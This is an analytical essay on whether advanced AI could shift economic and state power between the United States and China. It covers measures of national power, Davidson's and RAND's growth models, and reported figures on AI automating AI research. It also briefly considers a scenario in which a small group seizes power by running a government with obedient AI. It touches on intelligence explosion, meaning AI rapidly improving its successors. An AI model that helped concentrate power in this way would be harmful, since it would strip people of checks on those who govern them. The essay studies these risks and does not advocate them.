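# Advanced AI, state power and the strategic response to AI-driven economic change in the United States and China

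## State power, advanced AI and what counts as a strategic priority

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the relative size, wealth and security of states, mainly by changing what their economies can produce. The United States and China lead its development, so most of the debate concerns them. Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring, and political scientists have disagreed for much longer about how far wealth gives one state power over another. Governments have to act before anyone can settle either dispute. Whether the US and Chinese governments treat AI's economic effects as a strategic priority, or only talk as if they do, is a separate question.

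### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do all, or nearly all, the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary, so two forecasters who give dates for AGI may mean different things. Superintelligence means AI that clearly surpasses people at such work, though developers define this term differently too, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers all AI, so a US government document about "Super Intelligence" may concern an ordinary chatbot. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey (2026) points out in *AI by any other name*,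 and some agencies still wrote "AI" in early December.

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models, which in practice means advanced chips in data centers. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, raises productivity across many industries after a long period of adaptation. Adaptation is slow because firms have to reorganize their work, retrain people and write off old equipment before much of the gain appears.

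Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of that output which the quantities of labor and capital do not explain. Economists often write the relation as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor, α is capital's share of income, and A is TFP. Suppose that α is one third, and that in some year output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labor by 0.9 percent. Capital accounts for 1 point of the growth and labor for 0.6, which leaves 1.4 points for TFP: better methods, better organization, better technology.

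Estimates of AI's effect on these quantities differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) quotes, calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Late in 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extrapolated from its customers' use of them that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in labor productivity, or output per hour worked. The two figures measure different things, since output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. But in the formula above, that extra equipment would raise Acemoglu's figure by only about half, so most of the gap is real disagreement. Acemoglu relied on pre-2025 evidence about tasks, and the models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate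 because it sells the models.

By December 2026 AI could do much skilled intellectual work, especially where a computer can check the answer. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof took 17 million lines of code, which independent mathematicians then verified by machine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates how long a software task can take a human before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50 percent. This time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines, had reached about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). AI was weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found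 none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). AI was also speeding up its own development. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

### Three meanings of state power

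Textbooks usually define power by results. OpenStax's *What Is Power, and How Do We Measure It?* describes it as a state's ability to bring about the outcome it prefers in a given situation. Analysts who have to compare countries tend to count resources instead. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), for example, includes in national power all the resources and capabilities that a nation can draw on to pursue its goals. A country with great wealth and a large army that never gets its way is weak by the first definition but strong by the second. *Measuring National Power* (Treverton and Jones, 2005), a report on a workshop that the research organization RAND held with the CIA, includes both resources and results in its three levels of state power: the resources a state holds, its conversion of those resources into usable instruments such as a competent army, and the outcomes it obtains.

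Resources are the easiest part of state power to count. A CIA group combined GDP, population, defense spending and a rougher factor for technological innovation into a single index. Treverton and Jones report that it gave the United States about 20 percent of world power, China and the European Union about 14 percent each, and India about 9 percent. Russia had roughly 2 percent, level with Brazil and South Korea. Russia also had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so either the index left something out or an arsenal adds less to a state's power than one might suppose. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) leans toward the second view, using nuclear weapons as its example of immense strength that has little use beyond deterring other nuclear powers.

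Conversion helps explain why countries with similar measured resources perform so differently. Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, written for the US Army, cite the Soviet Union and Iraq. Both ranked as significant powers on some aggregate indexes until the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq's forces proved ineffectual in war. Their scheme starts with resources (technology, enterprise, skilled people, capital and physical materials) and adds what they call national performance: the outside pressures on a state, its capacity to govern itself and its society, and the ideas that guide it. Together these produce military capability, which they treat as the final expression of national power. This is a rather narrow view of economic power, since a state can also turn wealth into loans, sanctions, or control over something that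 others need to buy.

Outcomes come closest to what people ordinarily mean by power. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as the ability of A to get B to do something that B would otherwise not do. But B's original wishes are often unknown, so A may appear to have succeeded when B intended to act that way all along. Resources are also poor predictors of outcomes. Tellis and colleagues cite a study of disputes and wars between 1816 and 1976 in which the side with greater military capabilities on the eve of war won less than half the time. They suggest that the stronger state may have converted its resources badly, cared less about the dispute, or held the wrong kind of resources for that contest.

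Scholars disagree about whether to measure power by outcomes. Hart (1976), in *Three Approaches to the Measurement of Power in International Relations*, concludes that control over events and outcomes is the best measure, partly because it is the only one that allows for collective action. For instance, no single member of the oil exporters' group OPEC could afford to raise the price of crude without the others. Tellis and colleagues leave outcomes out because intelligence agencies need to recognize a future rival before any contest takes place. For AI, it is hard to avoid following Tellis and colleagues, since most of the outcomes lie in the future. The danger is mistaking a count of chips for influence. Clancy and Naugle, for example, propose to measure national power in AI by a country's total compute and the number of leading models it can field across successive generations, both of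 which are resources. In their own model, total compute can mislead because a country rich in chips grows only until it runs short of the electricity or water to use them.

AI may also change which resources are worth having. *National Power After AI* (2021), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that major innovations change the value of what states already own. It objects to the habit of asking how much faster or stronger AI will make existing aircraft, businesses and nations. Railroads benefited countries rich in the raw materials of steel, and the Industrial Revolution made industrial capacity central to national power, though over decades. If the paper is right, an index with fixed weights for population and GDP could be accurate today and badly wrong in twenty years. The argument is an analogy, however, and it gives more reason to think the weights may shift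 than to predict in which direction. The paper's main suggestion is that methods that need a lot of data may favor authoritarian states which already catalogue their populations, but it offers this only as a possibility.

### From capability to policy

The argument that AI will alter the standing of states, and that governments will respond, runs through seven terms:

capability → use in the economy → growth → power → official belief → institutional action → resource and trade policy

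Each arrow stands for a separate claim, which can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A model that can do an accountant's work adds little to output until firms use it. The Council on Foreign Relations regards AI deployment as fairly independent of AI development, so the countries with the best models need not gain the most. (The spread of a technology's use within one economy is usually called adoption. Technology diffusion, strictly, is the spread of know-how from one country to others by trade, copying, publication or theft, but many writers use "diffusion" for both.) Use may also fail to show up as growth, or show up late. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said that the effects of generative AI on productivity had not really started to appear. Whether growth from AI would feed on itself and widen an early lead is a question for formal growth models. Whether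 that growth would give a state more power depends on conversion.

Governments can respond to advanced AI years before it affects GDP, because officials act on what they believe, and a forecast or a rival's announcement can be enough to move them. Officials can also expect a transformation and do nothing, because no agency has the authority or budget to act or because another crisis has their attention. Policy then affects AI capability. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a government that fears an adversary's AI directs workers, electricity and water toward its own AI, which gives the adversary a reason to interfere with those supplies. Expectations alone can lead both governments to behave this way.

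### A yardstick for strategic priority

Governments call many aims priorities. In a stricter sense, a strategic priority is an aim that a government states, funds, and makes sacrifices in other areas to pursue.

Official statements are the easiest evidence of a strategic priority for a government to produce. They show what officials want others to hear, and critics can hold the government to a statement that includes a date or quantity. The order that renamed AI was also an official statement, but the new name didn't commit anyone to building anything.

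Spending is better evidence of a government's priorities, provided the government itself is spending the money. Private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, according to a Stanford estimate that the Council on Foreign Relations repeats, but private investment is weak evidence of either government's priorities. The Council's other estimate, that the Chinese government spent $900 billion over a decade, is more direct evidence, but it also covers quantum technology and biotechnology.

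The hardest of these tests to pass is making sacrifices elsewhere, because a government with a growing budget can fund a favored aim without giving anything up. Taking money from another program, forgoing export sales or angering voters who live beside a new power line would all count.

Isolating the effect of AI also requires asking whether the policy would exist without it. States built power stations, protected chipmakers and raised tariffs long before large AI models existed. A mine approved in 2015 is not evidence of a response to AI, even if the minister mentions data centers when it opens. Usually AI will explain only part of a policy. It may enlarge an old policy, speed it up, or give officials a new justification for something they already wanted. Distinguishing these cases requires checking when the policy began, what reasons officials gave at the time, and how its size or design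 changed after AI entered the discussion.

### The yardstick applied to Apollo

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The American space program that followed is a useful test case, in which rivalry with the Soviet Union takes the place of AI.

The United States declared the Moon landing a priority and funded it. In spring 1961 President John F. Kennedy approved a landing by the end of the decade, and a presidential memorandum of April 11, 1962, listed in the JFK Library's *James E. Webb's Career*, gave the Apollo program the highest national priority. At a White House meeting that November, James Webb, the head of NASA, called the landing one of the agency's top priorities. Kennedy wanted it understood as the top priority of the entire government, according to a Kennedy Library announcement carried by SpaceNews. Budget officials put the cost through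 1967 at $16.4 billion, and Apollo took three quarters of NASA's budget, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* (2002).

The record is mixed on whether Apollo's priority required sacrifices elsewhere. Its official rating put it ahead of competing programs for attention and material. The government had already withdrawn that rating from Mercury, an earlier human spaceflight program, partly so that the rating would keep its meaning. The priority also hurt Kennedy politically. The Space Review describes how scientists and liberals criticized it, and how conservative criticism troubled him more as he looked toward the 1964 election. But when Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, sought over $400 million more, Webb at first refused to request it and would not let him take it from space science. Kennedy ultimately added no money and did not change the schedule. By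 September 1963 he was telling Webb he worried that without a military use the program would "look like a stunt", in remarks that the JFK Library (2011) released.

Apollo was still clearly a strategic priority, so refusing to pay some costs does not by itself prove that a government isn't serious about an aim. Extra money might not have achieved much anyway. According to NASA's account, the Lunar Module set the pace of the whole program, and its designers faced technical problems that more funding could not have solved.

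A smaller program would have existed without the rivalry. Apollo was under way before Kennedy set the landing goal, with the more modest aim of flying around the Moon, and he approved no significant increase for it until the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. In the November 1962 meeting, Kennedy told Webb that the Soviet Union had made the matter "a test of the system", and a minute later said "I'm not that interested in space". Yet there was no solid evidence at the time of a Soviet lunar program. The Soviet leadership had not committed to a landing and did not believe that the Americans were serious about theirs.

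## Whether an early lead in AI can become lasting economic dominance

The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon but remained a superpower for another two decades. Coming second in AI would matter far more if the leader's advantage kept growing by itself. Technological leads have usually shrunk because followers could copy inventions more cheaply than the leader could develop them. Some researchers think that AGI might break this pattern and leave one country producing nearly all of the world's output.

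Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that an early lead in AI could become lasting economic dominance. The essay comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, and Davidson calls it speculative and its conclusions tentative. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for its holder to dominate the world. Davidson asks whether a country could gain such a lead, usually imagined as military, through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He leaves aside whether others would use force to stop it.

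### Growth that speeds up

Output has grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same, so a US economy eight times as large as Britain's today would still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects AGI, once it can do physical as well as intellectual work, to make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. The production function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), in which output (Y) depends on technology (A), capital (K) and labor (L), helps to explain why. A country can now turn output into more capital fairly quickly, but not into more workers, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less than the one before. If machines could do everything that workers do, output could buy labor too. Doubling both K and L doubles Y, so investment would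 no longer have diminishing returns, and growth could continue at a steady rate even without new technology. If the larger economy also did more research, A would rise, and so would the growth rate.

To show what this does to relative sizes, Davidson uses a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate is k × Y, where Y is current output, so an economy that is twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1.

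| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The smaller economy's growth rises from 1 percent a year to almost 2, while the larger one's rises from 2 percent to 100 percent. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so real growth would have to fall below the equation's predictions before then. The leader's dominance would depend on how much it grew before shortages of energy, materials or new ideas slowed it down. Davidson thinks that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it. He finds it plausible that output could double in a matter of weeks at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

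### Trade and self-sufficiency

The example treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade with one another share the benefits of a larger economy, so Davidson accepts that trading blocs matter more than countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need to produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

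Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would bring the US share to about 70 percent. Eight times 25 percent would be 200 percent, so the estimate makes sense only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American to foreign output. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent. AI may not help one country as much as steam and cotton mills helped Britain. But the United States and its allies would not need such a large rise as a bloc, since they already produce more than half of world output.

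No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and an America cut off from trade would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, has learned over decades. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. Suppose the United States has passed 50 percent of world output, and a sudden end to trade cuts production everywhere to a third of its previous level. The United States would still have more than half of what remained and would still grow faster than the rest. Foreign governments that understood this might agree to terms of trade that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell. If economies were doubling every year or every week, a few weeks of slower growth would be a small loss compared with the gain from dominance.

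This reply assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output. A country that supplies software and designs might lose more than the countries with the factories. The reply also assumes that rapid growth would continue without the suppliers that helped make it possible. Both assumptions look more plausible for a bloc that includes the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan than for the United States alone.

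### Copying the leader

The objection that worries Davidson most is that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States during parts of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed. AI companies also copy one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson thinks that even this announcement made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

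Ordinary commerce would spread the technology even without theft. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and American AI would be most valuable when combined with them. Davidson imagines American superintelligent systems instructing workers in a German factory on how to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. American AI companies would compete fiercely for such business. The US government could forbid these deals, but the companies would lose a great deal of revenue, and Chinese companies might take the customers.

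Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He doubts that the United States would make that effort against other democracies, because it would leave everyone poorer, including Americans, and offend values that many Americans hold. It might happen anyway if a small group seized power, ran the government and much of the economy with obedient AI, and blocked trade that helped foreigners catch up. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies could extend their existing restrictions on chip exports and keep AGI from authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc if it were ahead.

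Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thinks Davidson makes copying sound too easy. Engineers work at human speed when they reverse-engineer a foreign product and adapt their own factories to produce it. If the leader's technology were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, it would make 50 years of progress in six months, and a follower that needed a year to copy a product would end up with something long obsolete. Kokotajlo also expects spying to become harder, since AI systems would replace the people who now know the secrets and might leak them.

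Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention, because the copier can use AI too and starts with more clues. Kokotajlo was picturing a follower country whose AI was far worse than the leader's, while Davidson was picturing one that could build or buy something comparable. Davidson granted that a six-month lead during extremely fast progress might leave followers with AI too weak to keep up. But he expects progress in AI software to hit limits at some point, after which others could catch up while the leader was still multiplying its robots and factories. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have most of the world's useful physical capital by then.

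Much of their disagreement is about how quickly machines could build more machines, which can't be measured directly because no economy of self-replicating robots exists. Davidson considers an extreme case in which a single company tries to outgrow the world. The company starts with $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's equipment doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion within the nine months. But Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI is a doubling time of about a year, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later judged faster doubling more plausible because the company's AI would keep improving well beyond AGI, but he still considers it unlikely that a company would outgrow the world.

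A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would also set a precedent for later splits within the bloc. If 51 out of 100 people with equal wealth formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who saw this coming might refuse to join, though some might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. Davidson thinks a common ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a bloc together. A single country faces less risk of a split because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

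Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests such a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 60 percent of those resources.

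### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Davidson's equation contains no term for copying, so it can't show how much copying a follower would need to stay competitive. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma's 2026 study for RAND, builds a model that can. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens through its own economic feedback until the follower cannot close it in time to matter. By this definition, whether a lead is decisive depends on whether it tends to grow, rather than on how large it is.

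The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- Δx, the gap in technology, or how productive each unit of human or AI labor is;
- Δz, the gap in deployment, or how much AI labor each economy puts to work;
- Δh, the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centers and power available to run AI;
- Δκ, the gap in other capital per person.

All the gaps are natural logarithms of ratios. Zero means parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. The gap in income per person is then

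Δy = α × Δκ + (1 − α) × (Δx + Δz)

where α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. Suppose that the leader's technology is twice as good and that deployment doubles its effective labor relative to the follower's, while both have the same capital per person. Δx and Δz are each 0.69, so Δy is 0.97 and the leader's income is about 2.6 times the follower's. As the leader invests and its capital grows in proportion, the ratio rises to 4.

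The leader begins with a temporary head start, after which the gaps change by themselves. If hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the outcome:

yearly change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δz

yearly change in Δz = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz

The coefficient λx is normally negative and represents copying. At −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. λz is also negative, because followers catch up in deployment and the leader runs out of new uses. β measures how much an economy improves its AI by using it, and ρ how much better AI increases its use. These two coefficients make a flywheel, in which deployment brings experience, experience improves the AI, and better AI leads to more deployment. When λx and λz are both negative, the lead grows if

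β × ρ > λx × λz

That is, the flywheel has to be stronger than the forces that pull the two economies back together.

In one of Sytsma's scenarios, which he calls the development flywheel, the sample values are 0.9 for both β and ρ and −0.2 for both λx and λz. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. For example, a technology gap of 0.1 sustains a deployment gap of 0.45, because better technology then adds 0.09 a year to the deployment gap and catching up removes the same amount. Learning from that much extra deployment would add about 0.4 a year to the technology gap, while copying would remove only 0.02.

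In the scaling-wall scenario, larger models no longer improve AI much, and followers catch up quickly. β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and λx and λz are both −0.25. The lead fades because βρ, at 0.005, is smaller than λxλz, at 0.0625. The same technology gap of 0.1 now sustains a deployment gap of only 0.04. Learning then adds 0.002 a year to the technology gap, while copying removes 0.025.

Hardware changes the picture when there isn't enough of it. The leader cannot deploy more AI than its chips and power stations allow, which slows the flywheel. But a richer country can also afford to build more of them. Sytsma uses μ for the strength of this effect and λh for the rate at which a hardware lead erodes. If other investment adjusts quickly, reinvestment alone can make the lead grow when

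β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

A hardware shortage can therefore help either the leader or the follower. In Sytsma's stable-gap scenario, the coefficients satisfy the flywheel condition (0.08 against 0.0225), so the lead would grow without limit if hardware were unlimited. When hardware is scarce, the second condition applies and is not met (0.01 against 0.015), so the gap stays bounded. In the development-flywheel scenario, the leader reinvests more and learns more from deployment. The second condition is then also met (0.09 against 0.02), and the follower lacks the money to overcome the shortage.

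A lead can also grow without any contribution from deployment or hardware. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the leader keeps enough of the benefit, λx becomes positive and the technology gap widens on its own. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. Since λz stays negative, any positive λx pushes the right side of the flywheel condition below zero, which is enough to make the lead grow.

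### The simulations and their limits

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations. He varied the head start from 3 to 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly.

In each combination of head start and investment speed, between 20 and 24 percent of the runs converged, meaning that the early lead tended to fade. The share that reached a 100-fold gap in income within 20 years ranged from 39 percent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 percent, with a two-year head start and fast investment. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the remaining runs the gap grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average about 30 percent richer. The length of the head start hardly changed how many runs converged,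 but it had a large effect on how many reached a 100-fold gap.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) included an intelligence explosion and took about ten years on average. Another 80 reached the gap mainly by reinvesting in hardware, which took longer. Only two relied on the development flywheel alone, because a leader whose deployment was growing that fast usually ran short of hardware first.

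These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they aren't forecasts. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, and a positive value produces an intelligence explosion, so roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had one built in. About 78 percent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the others. If the chance of an intelligence explosion were 10 percent and nothing else changed, about 13 percent of runs would be expected to reach a 100-fold gap, instead of half. The simulations are much more informative about the effects of an intelligence explosion than about its likelihood.

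The upper end of the range for λx is a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and assumes that automated research would make it improve four times as fast. He also assumes that half of this progress affects technology in the broad sense, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This gives a maximum of about 0.5. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the maximum would be about 0.2. He acknowledges that there is no historical evidence for β or ρ, and draws both uniformly from 0 to 1.

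He also assumes, for simplicity, that AGI can replace human labor perfectly, that nobody misuses it or loses control of it, and that the two economies exchange no goods, form no alliances and have no internal politics. If people still did much of the work, extra AI would add less to output, and a lead in deployment would usually take longer to affect incomes. He also holds the coefficients constant however wide the gap becomes. If large gaps made copying more rewarding, as Sytsma thinks possible, some of the runaway leads would settle at a very large but finite size.

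### What a follower could do

Sytsma then tests whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. He models two policy packages. With full-stack denial, the follower tries to cut the leader off from advanced compute and the supply chains behind it, which slows research and data center construction. With ecosystem containment, it tries to limit where the leader's AI can be used, through technical standards, government purchasing rules and restrictions in third countries.

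| Policy | Strength | Prevented, with intelligence explosion | Prevented, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The percentages give the share of runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap but stayed below it for 20 years. Denial works well when the lead depends on hardware and deployment, because it weakens several parts of the feedback at once. It mostly fails against an intelligence explosion, and when it does, even strong denial delays the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average. If the follower starts soon enough, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme outcomes in intelligence-explosion runs, and Sytsma concludes that how early the follower acts may matter more than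 how forcefully.

The interventions do poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because he made them so small. Strong denial lowers λx by just 0.06, so if λx is 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and the technology gap continues to reinforce itself. A policy that did more damage to the leader's research would do better, but the model can't show whether any such policy exists. The high success rates in the last column are based on only about 80 runs.

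American restrictions on chip exports are the opposite case, in which a leader tries to hold back a follower. In Sytsma's terms, such restrictions might slow copying, moving λx closer to zero, or widen the gap in hardware. He tested neither effect, so his figures for denial can't be used to judge the American policy. They better fit a China that had fallen behind and wanted to slow the United States. A country with a fifth of its rival's income per person would need to control something the rival could not easily replace.

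### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Because so much depends on λx, it matters whether AI already speeds up the research that improves it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives reasons to expect that it will. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year. The computing power used to train leading models has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3 each year. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add roughly another factor of 3. Together these are equivalent to more than a 30-fold yearly increase in training compute. Once AI's total intellectual work rivals that of people, the paper argues, total research effort will start to grow at closer to AI's rate.

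More effort does not always bring proportionally more progress. The paper itself predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up more than fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments. AI research partly relies on such experiments, since testing a new training method on a large model takes a lot of compute no matter how many AI researchers suggest one.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside an AI company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. On Anthropic's scale, an AI leads a task when it does most of the work from high-level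 instructions and people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. The rise in automation since February is so steep that moderate errors in the ratings would not erase it, but the level of automation is less certain because Claude was judging its own contribution.

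The share of research work Claude does is also different from how much it speeds research up. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the slower parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up one part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this problem because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is more direct evidence of acceleration, though the range around it is wide.

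Anthropic expects the trend to continue. According to The Decoder, the company has sketched three possible futures. Progress might stall because of shortages of chips or energy, which Anthropic considers unlikely. People might keep setting the direction while a company of 100 did the work of 10,000 or more, and Anthropic believes it is on this path. Or AI might take over the whole process of building its successors. OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely heavily on AI. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, puts the median researcher's use of coding agents at around $600 a day by late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. This figure measures how much AI the researchers use, but not how much faster they work.

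Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The same month, it released *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on its new model. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater investment in the organization.

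A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far less than AI doing that work alone. Both accounts could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing a great deal of useful work just to keep progress steady. Still, the October finding came from measurements, and an executive promoting new models has reasons to sound optimistic.

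Anthropic counted the tasks that Claude led, while Google looked at whether capabilities were rising faster, which may explain some of the contrast between their findings. Even a large speed-up at both companies would not show that λx is positive between the United States and China. American research would also have to gain more from AI than Chinese research does, and keep those gains from leaking out. If Chinese developers get a similar boost from their own coding agents, AI will improve faster in both countries and the gap need not widen.

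## Why wide use of AI may matter more than inventing it first

If American and Chinese developers both have capable AI, a lot depends on which economy makes better use of it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the states that pulled ahead in earlier industrial revolutions were those that spread new general-purpose technologies most widely through their own economies, whether or not they had invented them. He calls this spread "diffusion", meaning adoption throughout one country's economy, not the transfer of know-how between countries.

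Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries, such as steel or chemicals, and collecting monopoly profits from them. He says that one industry, however profitable, does little for productivity elsewhere. His 2024 essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* lists three features of a general-purpose technology: it keeps improving, it comes to be used in many industries, and its benefits depend on further inventions in those industries. The benefits of electricity, for instance, depended on redesigned factories and household appliances. In a 2025 podcast from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, Ding said that essentially every sector of the economy could use AI, which sets it apart from electric vehicles or quantum technology.

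### Three industrial revolutions

Britain became the most advanced economy between about 1780 and 1840. Sharma and Goswami (2025) recount in *Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions* that France trained elite engineers but did less than Britain to spread what they knew. Britain had flexible apprenticeships, and its mechanics had better access to technical publications and training, including night lectures at mechanics' institutes. Ding argues that this broad supply of mechanical skill did more than any single invention to spread machinery to many industries.

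Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemical breakthroughs, and the United States started well behind. But American engineers broke chemical processes into standard steps, such as distillation, that people trained in one industry could apply in another. Ding gives even more weight to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers adopted in almost every branch of industry. Land-grant colleges and technical institutes supplied the engineers.

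American GDP grew 5.3-fold between 1870 and 1913, while Britain's grew 2.2-fold. Part of that difference came from faster population growth, so GDP per person is better evidence. The United States had passed Britain on that measure by 1900. Sharma and Goswami attribute the American surge to electricity, noting that by 1912 the United States produced twice as much electricity per person as Germany and five times as much as Britain. But those figures date from at least a decade after the United States passed Britain in GDP per person, so machine tools fit the timing better.

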